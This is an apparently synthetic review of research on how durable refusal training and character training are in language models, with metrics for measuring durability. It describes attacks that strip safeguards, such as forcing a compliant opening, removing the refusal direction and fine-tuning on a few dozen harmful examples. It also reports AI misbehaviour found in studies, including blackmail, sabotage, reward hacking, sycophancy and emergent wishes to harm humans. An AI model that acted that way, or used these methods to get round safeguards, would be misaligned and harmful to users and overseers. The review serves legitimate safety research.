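# Measuring how well refusal training and character training hold up under fine-tuning, jailbreaks and unfamiliar settings

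## Refusal training, character training and the claim that character lasts longer

Refusal training and character training are two ways to make an AI language model safe to use. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar ones. In character training, they teach it a described set of traits and values, such as honesty or concern for other people, and expect it to behave safely in many situations as a result. The two overlap, since a model with a caring character will also refuse some requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both.

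Three things can weaken a model's safe behaviour after training. Someone may train the model further, either to remove its safety training or to teach it something new. Someone may write a hostile prompt, known as a jailbreak, which leaves the weights unchanged. The model may also encounter a setting unlike those in its safety training, even without an attack, as when a model trained on chat is deployed as an email agent with nobody monitoring it. Many researchers expect character to hold up better than refusals under these pressures. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) treat this expectation as a hypothesis in *It's Just a Small Weapon* and list findings for and against it.

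### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them by having the network predict the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages and code. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

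Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has it imitate example conversations token by token. Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and its commonest simple form is direct preference optimization (DPO). Take a prompt x, a preferred answer r and a rejected answer h, and write p for the probabilities of the model in training and p₀ for those of the model it started from. DPO minimises

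−log σ( β [ log( p(r|x) / p₀(r|x) ) − log( p(h|x) / p₀(h|x) ) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the starting model and the rejected one loses it. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. Some developers also insert a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which the model goes on predicting documents, but documents that the developer has chosen for their content.

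Any of these stages can update all of a model's weights or train only a small add-on, called an adapter. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a square matrix with 4,096 numbers on a side, an adapter of rank 64 trains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the original 16.8 million. This lets researchers on a small budget train a character into an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, but people who want to remove the model's safety training can use the same method.

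### Why refusals look narrow

Refusal training applies these methods to a narrow range of examples. Developers collect harmful prompts, then either run SFT on refusals or run DPO with refusals as the preferred answers and compliant answers as the rejected ones. Two findings from 2024 gave refusal training its reputation for fragility.

Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, but if an attacker forces it to open with "Sure, here is", it will often comply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so safety training changes little after the opening. They prove that if the base model gives each later token of the refusal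 a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of those later predictions to the weights stays below C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network. Training relies on this sensitivity to change the predictions, so as ε shrinks, learning becomes concentrated in the opening tokens.

Their measurements support a weaker version of this claim. Across 256 harmful instructions given to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions and then settled around 0.5, well short of 1. When ε is 0.5, the bound equals C and rules nothing out, so the proof explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

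Later work also suggests that the shallowness comes from the usual training recipe, not from safety training in general. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) summarises research reporting that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a different design, in which the model writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. With this design, the gap between the safety-trained model and its untrained counterpart spreads over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. The network also still has the relevant information deeper into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that an internal signal separating harmful from harmless text grew stronger as the answer went on, and that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer brought out refusals. Ordinary refusal training seems not to connect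 that signal to stopping.

The other 2024 finding is that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal. Activations are the long lists of numbers a network computes at each token, which researchers treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

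More recent work has found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to help with crime to declining a question too vague to answer. In Google's Gemma 2, the typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any one of them raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests.

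"One direction" is therefore too simple an account of how models represent refusal. It still describes fairly well how little it takes to remove a safety refusal, at least in the three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Joad and colleagues studied. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that finding refusal in one place does not show that all of a model's safety is a filter added at the end.

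### Two recipes for character

Character training starts from a constitution, a written description of the traits, values or rules that the developer wants the model to have. Companies have kept most details of their methods private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*, with eleven constitutions of about ten first-person statements each. The humorous one includes the line "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Other constitutions describe a poetic persona, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a deliberately misaligned one that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding answers.

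Training has two stages, DPO and then SFT. In the first, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its instructions and answers a set of prompts in character. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student with the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected. In the second stage, the student writes its own SFT data, which consists of 10,000 self-reflections and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both parts. The self-reflections are a thousand responses to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. This data is meant to add nuances that the constitution's ten sentences leave out. Both stages use LoRA adapters of rank 64.

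In *Opening the black box of character training*, a co-author's account of the project, Lambert (2025) says that character is easy to imprint and that the hard part is getting the data to match the intention. This is mixed evidence for durability, because the same recipe, with the same number of transcripts, produced both the benevolent persona and the saboteur.

Maiya and colleagues started from models that had been through ordinary post-training and could already refuse. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama declines in one short sentence, and the sarcastic, casual and protective versions also decline, each in its own voice. The study therefore measured the effect of adding character training to models that already refused. In its robustness tests, the trained personas passed more often than those created by instructions in the prompt or by direct manipulation of activations.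 The tests did not compare character training with refusal training.

A newer recipe combines three kinds of training and can begin before the model has learned to chat. Its distinctive stage is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which another language model writes many articles, stories and other documents about the model's values, in the style of pretraining text, for the model to train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's version in *Teaching Claude Why*. It starts with SDF on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably, followed by SFT on conversations and then RL in a varied set of environments. They found that the model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same content rewritten as chat. They guess that this is because pretraining has already taught the network to pick up facts from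 documents, whereas chat examples may teach it only that the assistant tends to make such claims.

Khursheed and colleagues built a small version that outsiders can inspect, using OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. Their constitutions share five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so any change in them is easy to see. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents for SDF. For SFT, gpt-oss-20b answered questions with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers kept the answers that fitted the constitution and trained the model on them without the constitution in the instructions, a technique called context distillation. RL followed for 60 steps, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 grading each answer against the constitution. One of the five rules is in effect an instruction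 to refuse, so even here character training differs from refusal training in how much it covers.

### The argument for character

The argument that character training lasts longer starts from the idea that refusals are narrow. If refusing a request depends on the first few words of the response, and on activations that a single subtraction can cancel, an attacker needs to change very little to stop the model from refusing.

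Character training, by contrast, covers a wide range of situations. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) built training conversations around fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains that include medicine, law and engineering. Truthfulness might mean correcting an unsupported medical claim in one conversation and distinguishing measured results from assumed ones in another. The newer constitutional training methods also vary the format, so the same value appears in an essay, a short story and a piece of advice.

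The next step in the argument is that such teaching also works in cases that training didn't cover. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for preferring judgment to unexplained rules, since a rule covers the situations its author foresaw, while a model that has learned the rule's purpose can work out what to do in others. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) makes the point in terms of data, arguing that examples of good behaviour fit many possible values. In its toy experiment, two models with identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences learned different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

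The best evidence for this step comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could gain something through blackmail, sabotage or framing a person for a crime. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%. They then trained on conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, and three million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million. They attributed the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. Where such training leaves gaps, they argued, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, including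 those learned from science fiction about AIs. These results are good evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar settings, but they don't show whether its effects last, because the tests came straight after the training.

The last step in the argument that character training is durable is the claim that broadly taught behaviour is harder to overwrite. The usual intuition is that such behaviour is stored redundantly. A few hundred bad examples about medicine contradict the model's training on medicine but leave its training on law, engineering and friendship untouched, so an attacker would have to provide bad examples in those subjects too. But a trait can show up everywhere either because the network stored it many times or because it stored it once, in a place that every kind of answer draws on. Only redundant storage makes the trait durable, and you cannot tell from breadth of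 behaviour alone which kind a model has.

### The rival argument

The main evidence for a single shared store is emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after training on bad answers in one narrow field. In the original experiments, published by Betley and colleagues in 2025, models trained to write insecure code also gave answers expressing a wish to harm humans or take over the world, though neither idea appeared in the coding data.

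Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain results of this kind with a general theory of chat models. To predict human writing, a network has to model the people and characters who produce it. Pretraining therefore yields many possible personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless in other ways too, so training on such code shifts the whole character. The theory also explains why the damage largely disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is no sign of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside GPT-4o, where Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent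 misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

If that is how models work, character training has a single point of failure. The persona that carries good conduct into new settings is also what an attacker needs to change, and one attack may change all of it. Both sides can draw on two findings about narrow training. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. In one run by Jagadeesh and colleagues, 5% of the RL data rewarded good behaviour in health conversations alone, and the model beat its baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. It is encouraging that good behaviour spread so widely, but the result also means that broad effects do not need broad training, and nothing in it suggests that bad behaviour would not spread the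 same way.

Defenders of character training can use the same theory to reply that, if training is evidence, a persona with more evidence behind it should be harder to dislodge. Suppose the odds favour a well-meaning Assistant by 10 to 1, and each bad example is twice as likely to come from a malicious one. Four bad examples are enough to make the malicious Assistant more likely, since 2⁴ is 16. If character training has raised the odds to 1,000 to 1, it takes ten. The reply is therefore only partly reassuring, because a hundredfold increase in the odds adds just six to the number of bad examples needed. These numbers are invented, however, and gradient descent does not literally update odds in this way.

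It is also unclear how far a single persona governs a model's behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. A model that did well on one test did only slightly better than average on the others, with a mean rank correlation of 0.107. The largest common factor explained 28% of the variation, against 15 to 21% expected by chance, so the scores have a modest shared component. Differences between one company's models are only indirect evidence of what happens inside any of them, but these results give little support to the strong form of either argument.

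### What each argument predicts

The two arguments disagree in ways that experiments can check.

| Pressure | If breadth protects | If one persona carries everything |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Undoing safe behaviour takes more data or more training than undoing refusals, and harm from a narrow dataset stays close to its subject | A small set of bad examples in one field drags down honesty, caution and the rest together |
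| Hostile prompts | Forcing the first words of an answer, or disguising a request, works less often | A prompt that swaps in another persona defeats every safeguard at once |
| Unfamiliar settings | Good conduct carries over to tasks absent from training | Good conduct carries over while the setting still evokes the Assistant, and drops sharply where it evokes someone else |

The case for character is least clear for hostile prompts. Askell and colleagues prefer judgment, but concede that firm rules make a model harder to manipulate, because an attacker can argue with a model that weighs reasons. Some attacks can be expected to succeed whatever the model's character. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that make models comply with harmful requests. They think these strings exploit faults in the network that portrays the Assistant, in which case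 the Assistant's values would not affect whether the attack works. They also expect a model to keep complying once its answer has begun that way, which is the same weakness that research on shallow refusals describes.

Kutasov and colleagues' evidence on unfamiliar settings already leans towards character training, though one result slightly supports the rival prediction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

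When further training changes a model's weights, how well its character lasts depends largely on what that training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Training on unrelated, harmless tasks is a milder test, and a character that easily persists through it might still be lost in training that rewards cheating.

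Both arguments could be right about the same model. Character training might let a model absorb more harmful training before it fails, but the failure might then affect all of its behavior at once, whereas refusal training would have failed sooner but left the model's honesty intact. An experiment that uses one amount of harmful data and measures one score could not distinguish this pattern from simple robustness or simple fragility, because the result would depend on whether that amount was enough to make the model fail.

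## What durability means and how to put a number on it

A claim that a model's safety is durable has to specify which behaviour lasts, what pressure it is under, and how much of that pressure it survives. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of burglar-proof safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

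AI researchers often define durability without specifying how strong an attack a model must withstand. Qi and colleagues, for example, call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by changing the model's weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than usual. Similarly, Jagadeesh and colleagues define "alignment persistence" as the robustness of aligned behaviour to adversarial pressure. But whether a safeguard counts as durable can depend on the attack's strength. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned a defence called Booster to withstand a weak fine-tuning attack of at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. On the open model Qwen3-8B, the tuned defence cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the full-strength attack, the score was 0.82 or higher with every version of the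 defence they tried.

The amount also needs a unit. For fine-tuning, it can be the number of harmful examples, training steps or passes through the data. For hostile prompts, it can be the number of attempts or the hours of skilled work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses hours. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took them 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. These times are for the whole product, including the monitoring models that companies add to screen requests and answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the model's own training.

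### From a curve to a number

Let B(c) be the rate of safe behaviour after an amount c of pressure, so that B(0) is the rate before any pressure. Plotting B against c gives a degradation curve. For example, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through a harmful dataset. Several defences delayed the decline in safety considerably, but none stopped it.

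Researchers can summarise such a curve in at least four ways. Budget to failure is the smallest cost that brings safe behaviour down to a chosen threshold τ:

budget(τ) = min over a of min { c : B_a(c) ≤ τ }

Here a stands for the attacker's choices, such as the dataset and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The formula takes the minimum over these choices because a determined attacker will look for the working method that takes the least effort. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which supplies much of the formal groundwork, calls a model strongly resistant if no amount of harmful training takes it past the threshold, and weakly resistant if crossing the threshold takes at least a stated number of steps. To measure resistance, it recommends trying learning rates from too low to teach the model anything up to high enough to ruin it.

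Hossain and colleagues put a version of this into practice, with 40 trials for each pairing of a model and an attack. They report the worst result across all attacks, and also the average across malicious ones as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would need to do. A test can only give an upper limit on the minimum budget, because a better attacker may find a method that needs less. Qi and colleagues, for example, broke published defences by repeating the same attacks with different random seeds. The minimum is also the wrong summary for some purposes. If the worry is that ordinary users will weaken a model by accident, typical settings are more informative than the worst ones, because nobody is searching for the worst.

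Retention is the share of the original safety gain that remains:

retention(c) = (B(c) − F) / (B(0) − F)

F is the floor, the rate of safe behaviour in a model that never had the safety training in question. Retention is 1 when the whole gain survives, 0 when none does, and negative when the model's rate of safe behaviour falls below F.

Half-life is the smallest amount of pressure, such as training steps, at which retention falls to one half. The name comes from radioactive decay, where each further half-life halves what remains. Language models may not decay this way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly. When retention drops suddenly like this, the half-life shows roughly where the drop occurs, but multiples or fractions of it can't be used to predict retention at other points.

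The area under the curve, divided by the largest cost tested, m, is the average rate of safe behaviour over the whole attack:

area(m) = (1/m) ∫₀ᵐ B(c) dc

It uses every measurement, but it depends on where the experimenter chose to stop.

### An invented example

Suppose a team fine-tunes two models on growing numbers of harmful examples. Model R has had refusal training, model C has had character training, and the floor for both is 5%. The models and all the figures are invented.

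| Harmful examples | R: safe answers | C: safe answers | R: retention | C: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 40% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 |

After ten examples, R is the safer model, but C has kept slightly more of its original gain. After 100, C leads on both measures. A team that tested only at ten examples could pick either model as the winner, depending on which measure it reported. It would also have little evidence that C retains more, because even with 1,000 test requests per model, the sampling error on the difference in retention would be about 0.02, which is larger than the difference itself.

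Budget to failure depends on the threshold in the same way. At a 90% threshold, R lasts longer, because it falls to 90% at ten examples, when C is already lower. At 80%, the two models tie at about 16 examples, assuming linear interpolation between measurements with the number of examples on a log scale. At 50%, R fails after about 63 examples and C after about 160. C's half-life is also about three times R's, roughly 170 examples compared with 58.

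C has the larger area over the full run, averaging 40% safe answers against 29% for R. If the team had stopped at ten examples, R would have led by about 94% to 88%. The area also depends on joining the points with straight lines on an ordinary scale, where nine-tenths of the run lies between 100 and 1,000 examples, and the team took no measurements between those two points.

The floor can also change which model has the higher retention. If both models had been trained from a model that was already safe 80% of the time, the same rates after ten examples would give R a retention of 0.53 and C only 0.42. This could easily happen in practice, since Maiya and colleagues character-trained models that could already refuse. Retention in such a study would cover only the few points of safety that character training added.

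Someone choosing which model to release mostly needs the absolute rates, because a harmful answer is just as bad for the user whatever level the model started from. Retention comes closer to measuring whether one kind of training lasts longer than another. Because the conclusions depend so much on the choice of measure, a study should publish the whole curve and fix its threshold and floor before seeing the results.

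### The tamper resistance integral

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) developed an area measure for open models and applied it to eleven. They objected to the common practice of testing a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, but both look the same at the end.

Their pressure is 500 steps of fine-tuning on biology text, with tests at the start and after every 100 steps. They used four versions of the attack: biology papers, synthetic conversations about biology, a set of hazardous biology texts, and a run that begins with harmless data and switches to harmful data partway. Each test asks 100 fixed questions per benchmark. Safety is the model's error rate on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Capability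 is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks, MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) multiplies the two at each step t and adds up the results over the run of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Because the TRI multiplies safety by capability at each step, it is above zero only if the model is both safe and useful at some point in the run. A model that is perfectly safe but useless for the first half, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half, has a TRI of zero. Multiplying its average safety by its average capability, both 0.5, would give 0.25.

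Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, followed by Qwen3 1.7B with 0.334. Size did not predict the ranking, since Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than both the 0.6B and 4B versions. Three of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. The one with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321. The one with representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous material, scored 0.297. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, came last, with 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the accompanying text. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316.

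These results are better evidence about TAR than about the other defences. Latent adversarial training beat the undefended model by 0.005, but changing the number of examples in each training step from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's own score by 0.022. The comparison also mixes models built on two releases of Llama. TAR's score is too low for either of these differences to explain. Its average safety was 0.917 out of 1, but its average capability was 0.144. A safety score of 0.917 means that it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing among four options would get about 25%. The model was probably failing to give usable answers at all, and the TRI rightly penalises this.

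Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that safety and capability sometimes recovered for a while instead of falling steadily. Such recoveries raise the area, but they should not raise the budget to failure, because an attacker can stop at the first failure and keep that copy of the model.

A more basic limitation of the TRI for comparing refusal training with character training is that it measures missing knowledge, not unwillingness to help. A model that knows the biology but would refuse to misuse it gets no credit for refusing. The TRI also has no floor and does not divide by the starting score, so a model can rank highly because it started with a good combination of scores, even if the attack damaged it as much as it damaged any other model. The general formula allows other safety tests, so a study of character could measure refusals or honest answers instead of using the biology questions.

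### Strength, capability, knowledge and coverage

Measuring durability requires a model's score before an attack as well as after it. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.64 before Hossain and colleagues attacked it and 0.90 afterward, among the highest of the models they attacked. That final score doesn't show that its safety training was easy to remove, because there was little to remove. The base version started at 0.31, apparently because it followed instructions badly, so its lower score is a poor measure of safety.

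Capability is also separate from robustness. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Capability can still distort the measurement, though. The harmfulness score in *TamperBench* rises when a model complies more often and also when its answers are more specific and convincing. After attacks, the instruction-tuned Llama models scored higher than their base versions despite refusing at similar rates, apparently because their harmful answers were better written. If character training improves or damages a model's writing, this kind of score will change even if the model complies just as often.

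Recognising harm is also different from refusing to take part in it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three chat models had a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction produces refusal-like words without changing the model's judgment of the request.

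They then fine-tuned the models to comply, using between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. A developer who runs the model could use that signal to block requests. But the signal would be a badly misleading measure of durability, because a model that now helps with requests it recognises as harmful would still get a nearly perfect score. Similarly, a character-trained model that can still recite its constitution after an attack may no longer act on it, so its behaviour needs a separate test.

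Breadth of coverage is the range of requests and settings in which a model behaves safely before any pressure is applied. The UK AI Security Institute found systems that took hours to jailbreak for some requests but answered others in the same category of misuse without a jailbreak. Those answers are gaps in coverage, where B(0) was low. Jagadeesh and colleagues test breadth on 53 evaluations and persistence in separate experiments. Averaging over all requests mixes breadth with persistence, so a study should draw a curve for each category. It should also vary the attack data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires that resistance extend to harmful data the defender never saw, ideally from another subject, such as harmful question answering when the defence used toxic text.

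### Settings with no scale of severity

Everything so far assumes that an experimenter can vary the amount of pressure. Unfamiliar settings usually don't allow this. An email agent, a medical adviser and a role-play character differ from ordinary chat in different ways, so we can't say that one is ten times as large a shift as another. Conversation length is an exception, because we can count the turns.

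*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) used an artificial scale to test image recognition. It took 15 kinds of damage to a photograph, such as fog, blur and noise, and produced each at five levels of severity. It scored each network on its total error on the damaged images and on how much its error rose above its error on clean ones, with an older network, AlexNet, set at 100 on both scores. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on total error, but on the rise in error the newer networks were slightly worse than AlexNet. They had become more accurate on all images, and this accounted for most of their advantage on damaged ones. This is the same difference between absolute level and retention as in the example of R and C, measured in real networks.

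A programmer can add fog to an image in graded amounts, but some shifts can't be adjusted this way. For those, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares many models instead of many levels of severity. On four new sets of test images, a network's ordinary accuracy reliably predicted its accuracy on the new images. The paper defines effective robustness as the accuracy a network has beyond that prediction. Researchers could do the same for language models by plotting how safely many models behave in ordinary chat and in a new setting, then checking whether character-trained models behave more safely in the new setting than the trend predicts. This would take far more trained models than most studies have.

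With only a few models, simpler summaries are more practical. If B_k is the rate of safe behaviour in context k, then

worst context = min over k of B_k
spread = max over k of B_k − min over k of B_k

Suppose one model is safe 95% of the time in four contexts and 40% in a fifth, and another is safe 80% of the time in all five. The first has the higher average, 84%, but its worst score is 40% and its spread, the gap between its best and worst scores, is 55 points. For an agent that might do serious damage in the fifth context, the second model is the better choice. The spread should never be reported alone, because a model that is unsafe in every context can have a spread of zero. Adding contexts can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, so two models should be compared on the same contexts. With few test requests in each context, the worst score will also partly reflect bad luck.

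### Incompetent models and bad characters

A model that can no longer write coherent answers will do well on most safety scores because it cannot give useful help with a crime. The clearest real case is the defense TAR. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score after an attack by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the required answer format explained 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers explained the rest.

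An attack that damages a model's abilities can also make the model look more dangerous than it is. When the researchers chose fine-tuning settings purely to maximise the harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests, but its answers may have had little practical use. The researchers therefore excluded any attack that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth of its original value. In the formula for budget to failure, this means taking the minimum only over attacks that leave the model's abilities mostly intact.

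That rule does not address TAR, because a limit measured from a model's own starting score ignores any damage the defence had already done. A separate check has to compare the defended model with the undefended one before the attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* includes this check as a condition called stability. With both checks, TAR's resistance no longer counts as durable safety. The comparison should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

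Another problem with the definition is that its formulas could give a bad character, like the saboteur Maiya and colleagues trained, an excellent half-life. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied how bad behaviour fares under further training that does not target it. They made 108 test models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in known ways. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer across rewordings, answer formats or repeated attempts, without anyone supplying correct answers.

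This training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. It usually increased sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method. If B is the rate of sycophantic answers, its retention was often above 1. Africa and Mani suggest that the training reinforces behaviour that is stable across prompts and averages away brittle behaviour. Their further tests only partly support this, because training the models on their own answers, without selecting for agreement, accounted for much of the reduction in brittle misbehaviour.

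Durability is therefore a property of whatever behaviour B counts, and whether that behaviour is safe is a separate judgment. Durability is also a drawback when developers get a character wrong, because the training that protects good values from an attacker may make the developers' own mistakes harder to correct. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* touches on this with an optional condition, trainability, under which a protected model should learn harmless new tasks about as quickly as an unprotected one. A more direct test for character training would reuse the formula for budget to failure, with the developer in the attacker's place, and count how many corrective examples it takes to remove an unwanted trait, with fewer being better.

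## How much harmful fine-tuning removes refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a refusal-trained chat model on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers can undo its safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of the early experiments. One team removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples and left its other abilities intact, and another removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340. A third used LoRA to fine-tune models that included Llama 2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those models refused every unsafe request in the test before fine-tuning and about 1% afterwards.

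Removing refusals from newer open models has not required more examples. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards from Llama 3 models with 51 harmful examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues searched for the worst attack on each of 21 open models, and every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, even though they limited how much capability the model could lose.

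The number of examples needed to remove refusals doesn't measure how much dangerous help an attacker then gets. To estimate this, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the share of dangerous requests that a model complied with by its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning increased this product more in larger models. The same few dozen examples therefore get an attacker more dangerous help from a large model than from a small one.

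### What to count

Researchers can measure the size of a fine-tuning attack in examples, training steps, tokens, computation or money, or by the share of its data that is harmful. Two experiments from late 2026 show that the choice of unit can change which attack looks larger. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained on 300 harmful examples for 600 steps, with one example in each step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used 400 conversations and 75 steps, with 16 conversations in each step. The first attack had eight times as many steps but showed the model half as many examples, counting repeats (600 against 1,200).

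Examples, steps and tokens rank two models the same way if the experimenter runs exactly the same attack on both, because all three rise together. The rankings can differ when the experimenter tunes the attack to each model, as the definition of budget to failure requires. For example, if one model fails after 100 steps of 16 examples each and another fails after 400 steps of one example each, the second took more steps to fail, but the first took four times as many examples.

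Measuring fine-tuning by computation accounts for the size of the model, because training a larger network takes more arithmetic per token. A model with 70 billion parameters that fails after 51 examples has taken about three and a half times as much computation to fine-tune as a model with one billion parameters that fails after 1,000 examples of the same length. The large model is therefore more durable by this measure, even though the small one withstood far more examples. The cost in money also depends on model size, and it needs a date because the price of renting processors changes. For an attacker who has to write or collect the harmful data by hand, the number of examples may still be the better measure of effort.

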